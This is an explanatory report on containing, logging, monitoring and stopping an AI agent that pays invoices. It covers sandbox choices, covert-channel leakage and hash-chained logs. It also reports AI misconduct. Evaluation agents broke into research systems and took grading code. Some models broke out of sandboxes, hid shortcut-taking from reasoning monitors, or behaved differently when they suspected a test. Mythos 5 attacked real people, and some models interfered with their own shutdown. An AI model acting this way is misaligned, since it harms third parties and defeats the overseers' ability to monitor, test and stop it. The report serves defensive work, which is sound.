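| Small virtual machine | The processor, the virtualisation software and part of the host's kernel | The host and the other virtual machines on it | Some memory and a short start-up delay |
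| Separate hardware | The network and the tools that manage both machines | Whatever the network lets the machine reach | A whole computer to buy and maintain |

A small virtual machine adds less overhead than many people expect. Amazon built one of the best-known systems, Firecracker, to run its cloud customers' code. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of about 50,000 lines that can start a virtual machine in roughly an eighth of a second and adds less than 5 MB of memory per machine. QEMU, an older general-purpose alternative, had more than 1.4 million lines. Firecracker comes much closer to Anderson's size requirement, although 50,000 lines is still a lot to test.

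A company can also put one boundary inside another, but that only helps if they don't fail together. Process restrictions inside a container depend on the same kernel as the container itself, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. A container inside a virtual machine is better because the virtual machine's boundary relies on different code.

Vendors now sell most of these options for agents. InfoQ (2026) describes OpenShell, an open-source system from the chip maker Nvidia that limits an agent's files, network connections and processes at the kernel level. Red Hat, which sells Linux to companies, is combining OpenShell with "confidential containers". These use hardware mainly to keep the host from reading the agent's data. A company worried about a compromised agent needs to protect the host from the agent instead, and it can't tell from the word "isolation" in a product description which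 protection it is buying.

The easiest improvement to the invoice agent is to remove its access to the command line. If an ordinary program opens the compressed folders before the agent starts, the agent no longer has to run code. That program needs its own sandbox because it handles files from strangers, but it doesn't need access to anything else.

### Outbound connections and credentials

A sandbox can keep an agent out of the host's files, but if it has an open internet connection, the agent can still send out every invoice it has read. The usual remedy is to block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. The company has to enforce the list outside the sandbox, on a machine that the agent's code can't reconfigure. The list should also cover internet address lookups, because each lookup sends a message to an outside computer.

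A small program can enforce this control because it only has to compare each destination with a list of allowed ones. But that comparison doesn't show who will read the data at the other end. If the company allows a popular file-sharing site because one supplier posts its invoices there, the agent can also upload files to a stranger's account on the same site. It would be safer for a separate program to fetch the supplier's files and pass them to the agent.

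Many companies can't cut the agent's connection to its model, because the model runs on its developer's servers and everything the agent reads has to be sent there. They can at least make that connection from the harness and keep the code sandbox offline, so that programs the agent writes cannot use it.

Credentials raise a similar problem. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the trade-off behind Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Reviewing each step by hand made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while standing credentials, which stay valid all the time, preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft chose to move control from the model to the software environment around it.

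The separate service that holds the bank credential can also hold any other password or key, and add it to an allowed request only after the request has left the sandbox. Code inside the sandbox then can't find these credentials, even if it searches every file. The code can still misuse an open connection, so the service has to limit which requests it allows.

An agent on an employee's own laptop is the hardest case, because the laptop holds so many of the employee's credentials. The browser is logged in to the company's systems, the mail program is open and there may be a password on the clipboard. *MXC Containment Policies to Control AI Agent Permissions and Access* (Nair, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is blocked from company systems because the laptop doesn't meet the company's security rules, and who asks an agent to fetch the information from the inbox instead. One answer,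 which Microsoft described in June, is to run the agent in its own Windows session under a separate user account. The agent then has its own desktop and clipboard, and Windows records its activity under the agent's name.

### What can leak through a permitted output

Even if all of these boundaries worked perfectly, the agent would still have to send something out to be useful to the company. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist, described the difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner.

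Some of the routes Lampson lists are easy to close. For example, an operating system can stop the program from saving the data in a file that the program's owner can read. The bill is harder to deal with, because the owner needs it to charge the customer and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. The hardest routes to close are what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine in a pattern, and another program on the same machine can detect that pattern from changes in its own speed.

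The invoice agent has a channel like this even if it can only make correct payments to real suppliers. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends ten genuine invoices a day, and a compromised agent uses the timing of its payments to send that supplier a competitor's bank details. The agent can make each payment in any of the day's 480 minutes, so each payment's timing carries log₂ 480, or about 8.9 bits, and ten payments carry about 89 bits. US bank details have at most 26 digits (nine for the bank and up to 17 for the account), which take about 86 bits, so the supplier could receive one competitor's details every day.

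Lampson's remedy is for the customer to control what goes into such a channel. The company could hold approved payments until five o'clock and release them in order of invoice number, so that their timing within the day no longer depended on the agent. The agent could still send one bit per invoice by choosing whether to pay it today or tomorrow, and the same bank details would take nine days to send. The drawback is that suppliers would wait until the evening for their money.

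Most companies should deal with email and the free-text reference on bank transfers before payment times, because both can carry far more data. The check can write the reference instead of the agent. But the arithmetic shows why companies shouldn't expect a vendor to promise that "no data can leave". They can only limit how much leaves and how fast. The most reliable way to protect the other suppliers' bank details is to keep them from the agent, which only needs to name a supplier so that the check can look up the account.

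### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft has a product for this layer, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October 2026, three days before Nadella's essay. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), starts from the position that an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

A developer declares which files, network destinations and other resources a task needs, and MXC picks a suitable container and enforces those limits while the task runs. The agent does not control the policy. The developer can put the whole agent in the container, or only its harness, its tools or the code it generates. Microsoft's example is a coding agent updating a website, which may read and write the site's code but only read the live server's configuration. The container is meant to block any change to that configuration, even if the agent concludes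 that making one is the quickest way to finish.

According to Microsoft's project page from the preview stage, MXC containers range from process sandboxes to full virtual machines, on Windows, Linux and macOS, and all use one policy format. The shared format is convenient for developers, but two agents with the same policy may have boundaries of very different strength. A company that buys "MXC containment" still needs to ask which type of container in the table above it is getting, and whether that type produces activity reports.

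It should also ask which mode is on. MXC has enforcement, learning and permissive modes. In SELinux, an older Linux security system, "permissive" means the system logs forbidden actions but lets them happen. Such a mode is useful for finding out what an agent needs before enforcing the limits. It is unsuitable for a working agent, because the policy can look finished even though it blocks nothing.

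An enforced policy can still allow too much. According to the project page, some policies generated during the preview were "overly permissive" and would be fixed before a wider release. A good policy for the invoice agent would allow only read access to the folder of incoming invoices and a connection to the payment check. MXC could then stop the agent's code from contacting the bank.

Microsoft has been slower to deliver the tools for managing these containers across a company. In June, it said a link to Agent 365, its system for overseeing agents, would be available in preview in July. The October announcement still listed Agent 365 controls for agents on employees' machines as coming "soon", along with a way for Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to distinguish an agent's activity from its user's.

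Part of this arrived in November, when Microsoft said on the 17th that Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices, was "rolling out" MXC policies on file and network access for supported agents. Nair reported three days later that the policies were in private preview and covered only process isolation, the lightest of the options. Administrators with access can set a folder to deny, read-only or read-write, for one known agent or for all agents that use MXC. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) notes that almost everything in the Intune announcements was in preview, and advises against putting private previews in a rollout plan.

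A cruder control is in public preview. Intune can mark a laptop as noncompliant if it runs an agent the company has banned, and Entra can then block that laptop from company systems. The October announcement promised to separate an approved agent's actions from those of the employee using it, which this control doesn't do. So a developer can use MXC today, but most companies can't yet set its limits centrally for all their machines.

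### Boundaries that have failed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious known failure of isolation. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation and believed it had isolated the agents, including the 1,200 or so on the unapproved message board. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

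These agents had been given hacking tasks, so they were far more likely to attack something than an agent that pays invoices. Even so, the boundary around the agents and the boundary between them both failed. The boundary between agents is easy to overlook. A company may isolate ten copies of the invoice agent from the internet but give them a shared folder, and whatever one compromised copy writes there can reach the other nine.

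A boundary can also fail because of a flaw in the software that enforces it. In November 2026, iTnews ran the headline *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. Firecracker has only 50,000 lines of code, but it needs the host's Linux kernel to run its virtual machines, so its security depends on the kernel's code too. This is a reason to install kernel updates quickly and to keep credentials off the host as well as out of the sandbox, but not to go back to containers, which expose more of the kernel.

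The UK's AI Security Institute looked at what a model can do once it is inside a network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

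The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real security team might have noticed them, but many companies don't monitor their networks overnight, and an attacker can afford many attempts at $168 each. The test is also little evidence of whether the models could escape a sandbox, because they began with a foothold in the network. It does suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a single perimeter defense. If the invoice agent's machine is on the same network as payroll and the customer database, one escape could expose both.

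OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Most companies can't cut off a working agent so completely, but the invoice agent comes close because other programs can bring in the invoices and its only outgoing connection can be to the payment check.

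### Whether stronger models need stronger containment

Nadella remarks that stronger models need stronger containment. But Microsoft wrote earlier, in *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, a post from the time of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, that models are "just software" and have no "magic powers" to break out of a virtual machine. This is still true of the model file, which is a set of numbers that other software multiplies, but it is less reassuring about an agent with a command line. Ordinary software doesn't study the machine it runs on and write new programs to get out, whereas the two Astra models did original research of roughly that kind.

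The best evidence for Nadella's remark is how quickly the institute's results changed. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the hardest network, but the later GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. A company that had tested its defences against Sol would have got a good result, but that result would not have meant much after an upgrade to Astra.

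A more capable model can evidently be much less likely to cross a sandbox boundary. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

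How often agents escape depends on how often they try and how often they succeed. If an older model tries in 39% of tasks and gets through a given boundary in 2% of those attempts, it escapes in about 0.8% of tasks. A newer model that tries in only 3.1% of tasks but succeeds 25% of the time would escape about as often. The success rates are invented, but they show how greater skill could cancel a twelvefold drop in attempts.

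The 3.1% figure does not justify relaxing the boundary, for two further reasons. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The figure also describes only what the model does without an attacker. If an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to look for passwords, the agent may use its skills to find them even if it would not have looked on its own.

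Nadella is right, but "stronger containment" could mean two things. A company can put a stronger barrier around the agent, for instance by moving the agent from a container to a virtual machine, but a more capable model may eventually find a flaw in that too. Or it can reduce what the agent can access. However capable a model is, it can't find a password that isn't on the machine, though it may still find a way to reach the machine that has it. Reducing access also tends to be cheaper, and it barely reduces the usefulness of an agent with a job as narrow as paying invoices. A coding agent that needs dozens of tools and outside services will have to rely more on the barrier.

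In either case the company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model. Replacing the model behind the invoice agent may take one line of configuration, and the new model will inherit the old one's sandbox, network list and access. Before the switch, the company can run the new model in a copy of that environment with fake credentials, tell it to try to escape, and see how far it gets.

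## Recording actions and checking them independently

Even if the permissions and the sandbox work, the company will sometimes need to find out what the agent did and why. Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave evidence that people can read, and companies to be able to reproduce how an outcome came about "without relying on the model to attest to it". The record therefore has to come from the systems around the model.

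### What the record should contain

Suppose a manager discovers in March that the company paid $3,100 in January for packaging it had cancelled. To reconstruct the payment, the manager needs the following:

| Part of the record | For this payment | What should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The email, the attached invoice and the text that reached the model | The mail server and the harness |
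| Versions | The model, its instructions and settings, the harness and the payment rules | The system that installs updates |
| Tool request | Pay this supplier $3,100 for this invoice | The payment check, on receiving the request |
| Permission decision | Approved, with the purchase order, account and running totals that the check looked up | The payment check |
| Approver | Nobody, because the amount was below $5,000 | The approval system |
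| Result | The bank's confirmation, with the amount and the account | The payment system |

These records might show that the purchase order was still open when the check approved the payment. In that case, the agent did its job correctly, and a buyer made the mistake by cancelling the order by phone without updating the purchase order.

The harness should log the request as well. If its copy differs from the check's, something altered the request on the way.

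The company has to save the text that the model received as well as a picture of each page, because a picture of an invoice won't show white text on a white background. It should keep these documents outside the log and put only a fingerprint of each one in the log. It can then delete an old email that contains personal data without disturbing the rest of the record.

The exact version of a model is harder to record. A company that runs an open-weight model can save a cryptographic hash of the weights file and later show exactly which model it used. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the company can usually record only the name and version number that the developer provides.

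The agent produces 480 of these records a day. If one of them records a bad payment, an employee who reads ten at random has about a 2% chance of seeing it. Programs should therefore compare every record with the bank statement and the purchase orders, and people should read the ones that don't match.

How long the company keeps the records also matters, and the law sets a minimum in some cases. Microsoft automatically logs use of its own Copilot for customers that have auditing switched on. It charges by use to log AI applications from other companies, and keeps those logs for 180 days. That would be long enough for the January payment, but a tampered model could misdirect money for more than 180 days before anyone noticed.

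### Replaying a payment

Giving the model the same invoice again may not reproduce the outcome. A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. A developer can make it always pick the most likely word, but the output can still vary because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A busy server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The difference is tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that word influences the rest of the response.

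The developer may also have retired the January model by March. The company's own records will have changed, since the invoice now appears as paid.

The steps around the model are easier to replay. The check is ordinary code, so it should reach the same decision if the company gives it the recorded request, the January rules and the records it looked up at the time. The company can also run the harness with the model's saved outputs in place of the model. Together these replays can confirm every step except the one in which the model turned the invoice into a request.

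For that step, the company can run the same model on the saved input 100 times, then another 100 times with one thing changed. If the model requests a payment to a stranger's account in 60 of the first 100 runs, but in none after the company removes the hidden line from the invoice, that line is almost certainly the cause. This doesn't reproduce the original run, but it can identify the cause, which is what the investigator most needs to know.

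### Making changes to the log visible

Nadella asks for "tamper-proof" evidence. That is hard to promise for any record, because some administrator can usually overwrite the disk. A company can more realistically make its log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it will notice a change.

The usual method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A simplified version multiplies the previous fingerprint (0 at the start) by 7, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first payment to $2,900.

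| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,100 | 0 × 7 + 3,100 = 3,100 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | $1,250 | 100 × 7 + 1,250 = 1,950 | 950 | 550 |
| 3 | $4,800 | 950 × 7 + 4,800 = 11,450 | 450 | 650 |

The second and third payments are the same as before, but their fingerprints have changed because each depends on the one above it. An auditor who wrote down "450" on the day can tell that something earlier in the log has changed.

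The toy rule is far too weak for real use. Changing the first payment to $2,100 would leave all three fingerprints unchanged. A real hash function such as SHA-256 covers the whole entry, including the account number and the time, and produces a 256-bit number. Its designers intended to make it impossible for anyone to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

Even with a real hash function, an administrator who changes one entry can recalculate every fingerprint after it, and the log will look consistent. So the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone the administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If it does this every hour, a dishonest administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries undetected, which for the invoice agent is up to 60 payments.

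To check a single payment in a chain, the auditor needs every entry between that payment and a fingerprint they already hold. A hash tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top.

With eight entries, this takes three rounds. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company hands it over with three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and checks that the final result matches the top hash they already hold. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

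The company can use such a proof in a dispute with one supplier without revealing its payments to other suppliers. A similar short proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's log, in the same order.

### What an intact log can leave out

The hashes prove only that nobody has changed an entry since the auditor received the top hash. If a compromised harness wrote a false entry, the log will preserve it. The hashes also can't prove that the log includes every action. Numbering the entries reveals deletions, but an action that no system recorded leaves no gap in the numbers.

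Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman describes how he found it on 4 July. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log recorded that Copilot had opened the file for them. If the user asked it to leave out the link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary but the log recorded nothing. A departing employee could have used this to read files for a competitor. It could also happen by accident, as it did when Korman was testing a product for Pistachio, a security training company.

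Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as a gap in the contents of audit events for files stored in SharePoint Online. Either way, an investigator could not have learned from the log which file Copilot had read, even though a hash tree built over that log would have passed every check.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in August and rated it "important", but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Nadella's essay now calls for "timely disclosure to those affected" when AI systems fail. By that standard, Microsoft should have told its Copilot customers that their logs might be incomplete, since many would have no other way to find out.

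The best protection against missing entries is to require that each action be logged before it can happen. The payment system can refuse any payment that arrives without proof that the check's approval is already in the log. A thief with the bank credential could still bypass the payment system, so the company also has to compare the log with the bank's statement every day.

Reading a file is harder to catch because no money moves, so there is no statement to check the log against. The file server has to record each read itself, regardless of what the agent includes in its answer. In the Copilot case, the log was complete only when the reply contained a link, so users could influence the record of their own activity.

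### How far to trust readable reasoning

Nadella says companies' access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, is non-negotiable. He rejects "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people can't read, as an excuse for hiding a model's reasoning. He concedes that readable reasoning is neither sufficient nor dependable.

There is a good case for monitoring an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. If an agent pays the wrong account, a log of its actions shows the payment, but its reasoning may show that it was following a line in the invoice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI developers and institutes, recommends the method but describes it as imperfect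 and possibly fragile.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has since provided an example of that fragility. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

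Together, these figures imply that for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and that the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46, if the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

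Avoiding such a penalty may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports training in toy settings with a penalty only on the final output. When the experimenters penalised a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, the admission disappeared from its reasoning as well.

Other developers have made Google's mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models can partly inherit the habit if developers train them on such reasoning early on. But OpenAI investigated its own similar accident and presented evidence that the accident had not made its models harder to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly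 agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

A model's reasoning can also be readable but wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had made an innocent mistake.

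The company should therefore store the invoice agent's reasoning and use it for leads, but never in the payment check. It should also ask the developer whether it is getting the full reasoning or a summary, and whether any penalty in training affected that reasoning. The company can't learn about training penalties from the transcripts.

### Using a second model as a checker

Nadella's call for model diversity also means that no important outcome should depend on a single model. If one checker misses 10% of bad invoices, adding a second that errs independently would cut the miss rate to 1%, while adding a copy of the first would leave it at 10%. Two different models would probably fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share p of bad invoices and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same invoice at a rate of p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the rate is 0.01 +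 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

Out of 1,000 bad invoices, one checker would miss 100. A fully independent second checker would cut this to 10, but the correlated one would leave 55. The company would pay for two models, and the second would catch less than half of what the first one missed.

Different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

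Models from the same company made more similar errors, but buying from two companies didn't guarantee different ones. A Google model and one from the firm Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues also found more similar mistakes among more capable models, in work done at the same time with a different measure. Today's models are much more accurate than the ones in these studies, so if the pattern has continued, their errors may overlap even more.

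The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong together, so it isn't a correlation of 0.6 and doesn't belong in the formula above. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice is fraudulent, two models that are both wrong always agree. The figure is more relevant when the agent must choose among several purchase orders that might match an invoice, because a second model that picks the same wrong order will seem to confirm the first.

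Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This task is more like the invoice example, so the result suggests that 0.5 is not too pessimistic. The true correlation may be lower, because fit is partly subjective, and whenever a human rater gave an unusual rating, every model would appear to make the same mistake.

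When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. It tended to overrate models from the same company most. A company that uses another model to measure its invoice agent's accuracy could overrate the agent in the same way, so it should have people check a sample of the grades.

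Giving the second checker different information probably helps more than choosing a different brand of model. For example, if a delivery is short but the invoice matches the purchase order, no model can detect the shortage from those two documents, but someone who counts the boxes can.

### Dividing responsibility within a team of agents

Adding checkers can also leave nobody responsible for the whole result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of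 the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would already cost $1,080 per patient across the group, at $4,000 per treatment.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another of the study's tasks, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

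Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review the work. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and the gap remained. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, often never ran the finished product on patient data, and tended to ignore or explain away harm outside their part. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one coder to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's files. Appointing that coder without the written requirements worked with three of the five models and unevenly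 with the other two.

Every team in the study ran on copies of a single model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would do better. They do show that adding reviewers is not enough by itself. If one agent reads the invoice, a second matches the purchase order and a third checks the account, each can do its part correctly while the company pays for something it never received. The company needs to make one agent or employee responsible for the whole payment and able to put it on hold. An agent needs much less access to hold a payment than the safety lead had in the experiment, where it could edit everyone's work.

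### What a clean test proves

Nadella wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including failures, attacks and system changes. Suppose the invoice agent handles 3,000 test invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So the company can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

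The agent handles 480 invoices a day, so a rate of 0.1% would mean one bad payment about every two days, or 120 over a working year of 250 days, worth up to $600,000. The real rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To rule out more than one bad payment a year, the company would need about 360,000 clean runs. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

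The calculation is also valid only if the test invoices resemble the real ones. Attackers don't send typical invoices, so a large random sample provides little evidence about prompt injection, or about a tampered model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular reference. The company has to write tests for these cases deliberately. It also has to start counting again whenever it changes the model.

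The fixed rules are easier to test. If the check refuses a $5,001 payment once, it will refuse it every time the other conditions are the same, so a few tests above and below each limit can establish more than processing thousands of ordinary invoices. The company should also cause failures on purpose, for example by disconnecting the log to confirm that payments stop.

### Models that suspect a test

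Test results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of the cases tested for UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a narrower figure from Anthropic, covering only cases where awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. Using tools that examine the model's internal workings as well as its text, Anthropic found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

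A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice used only one task for this comparison and calls the work very tentative. If the invoice agent behaved like Fable 5.2, a test that it recognised would understate its cheating about fivefold.

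peralice was also nearly misled by what the model wrote. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and its explanations made the grader look faulty. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. The code settled the matter, much as the bank's confirmation would for a payment.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lead it to do harm. Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. Similarly, an invoice agent might pay a strange invoice because it decides that the invoice is a test and no real money will move.

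The company can make its tests harder to recognise by using the real inbox. For a trial period, the agent proposes payments while employees continue to make them, and the harness passes the bank's real confirmations back to the agent. At 480 invoices a day, 3,000 invoices take just over six working days. Few of them will be attacks, so testers should email some of their own from outside, copying real suppliers' layouts. The agent may still suspect that these are tests, but the payment check will treat them like any other invoice.

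## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Testing will miss some faults, so the company also needs a way to stop the invoice agent while it is working. Nadella compares this to an emergency brake and says an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". EU law will also require a stop function for high-risk AI systems. Nadella doesn't say how quickly the agent should stop or what should happen to a half-finished task, and both matter a great deal when the agent is paying people.

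Stops seem to be rare. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, coded about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of those. The true share without a stop is probably lower, because a fault that someone stops in time often does no harm and never reaches a database. *The Law of Stop* argues for keeping the ability to stop a system at several points rather than relying on a single kill switch.

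### The parts of the brake

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task takes four steps, and the agent keeps running if any of them fails. A person or a monitoring program has to notice the problem, and someone with authority has to order the stop. The order then has to travel through a channel the agent can't interfere with, and something outside the agent has to enforce it.

The company's records help detect a problem only if a program checks them often. Comparing them with the bank statement at the end of the day might not reveal a fraud until 480 more payments had gone out, so stopping the agent in time requires a comparison every few minutes.

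Waiting for someone with the authority to stop an agent can take as long as detecting the problem. If only the finance director may stop the agent and the director is in a meeting for half an hour, the agent makes 30 more payments. It is better to let any accounts employee pause it without proving that something is wrong. OpenAI has gone further for its own models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process unless its staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so nobody has to decide to stop it. Thirty minutes may suit a research job, but the invoice agent could pay out $150,000 in that time.

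An order to stop an agent should not pass through the agent itself. When an employee types "stop" into the agent's chat window, the harness has to deliver the message and the model has to obey it, and either could be compromised. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests in which some leading models interfered with their own shutdown. Whatever enforces the stop therefore has to be outside the model.

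The payment check is the obvious place to enforce a stop on the invoice agent. The company only needs to add a rule that blocks all the agent's requests while the stop is in force.

### What each method leaves running

Refusing payments doesn't stop everything else the agent might be doing. It may have started sub-agents to read attachments, put jobs in a queue or scheduled a task for Monday morning. The company has four main ways to stop the agent, and each misses something:

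| Method | Typical speed | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Seconds | That copy of the agent | Sub-agents on other machines, queued and scheduled jobs, and anyone using a stolen token |
| Withdraw its access tokens | Seconds to hours | New requests under that identity, once each service rejects the token | Sub-agents with their own tokens, and jobs that other systems have already accepted |
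| Cut its network connection | Seconds | New requests from that machine | Programs on the machine, jobs elsewhere, and a thief on another network |
| Freeze the payment system | Seconds, if the company runs it | All new payments, including a thief's | The agent itself, which can still read and leak data |

None of these methods recalls a payment that the bank has already accepted. Freezing the payment system also blocks the company's genuine payments, so refusing only the agent's requests is a better first step if the thief has no other access to the system.

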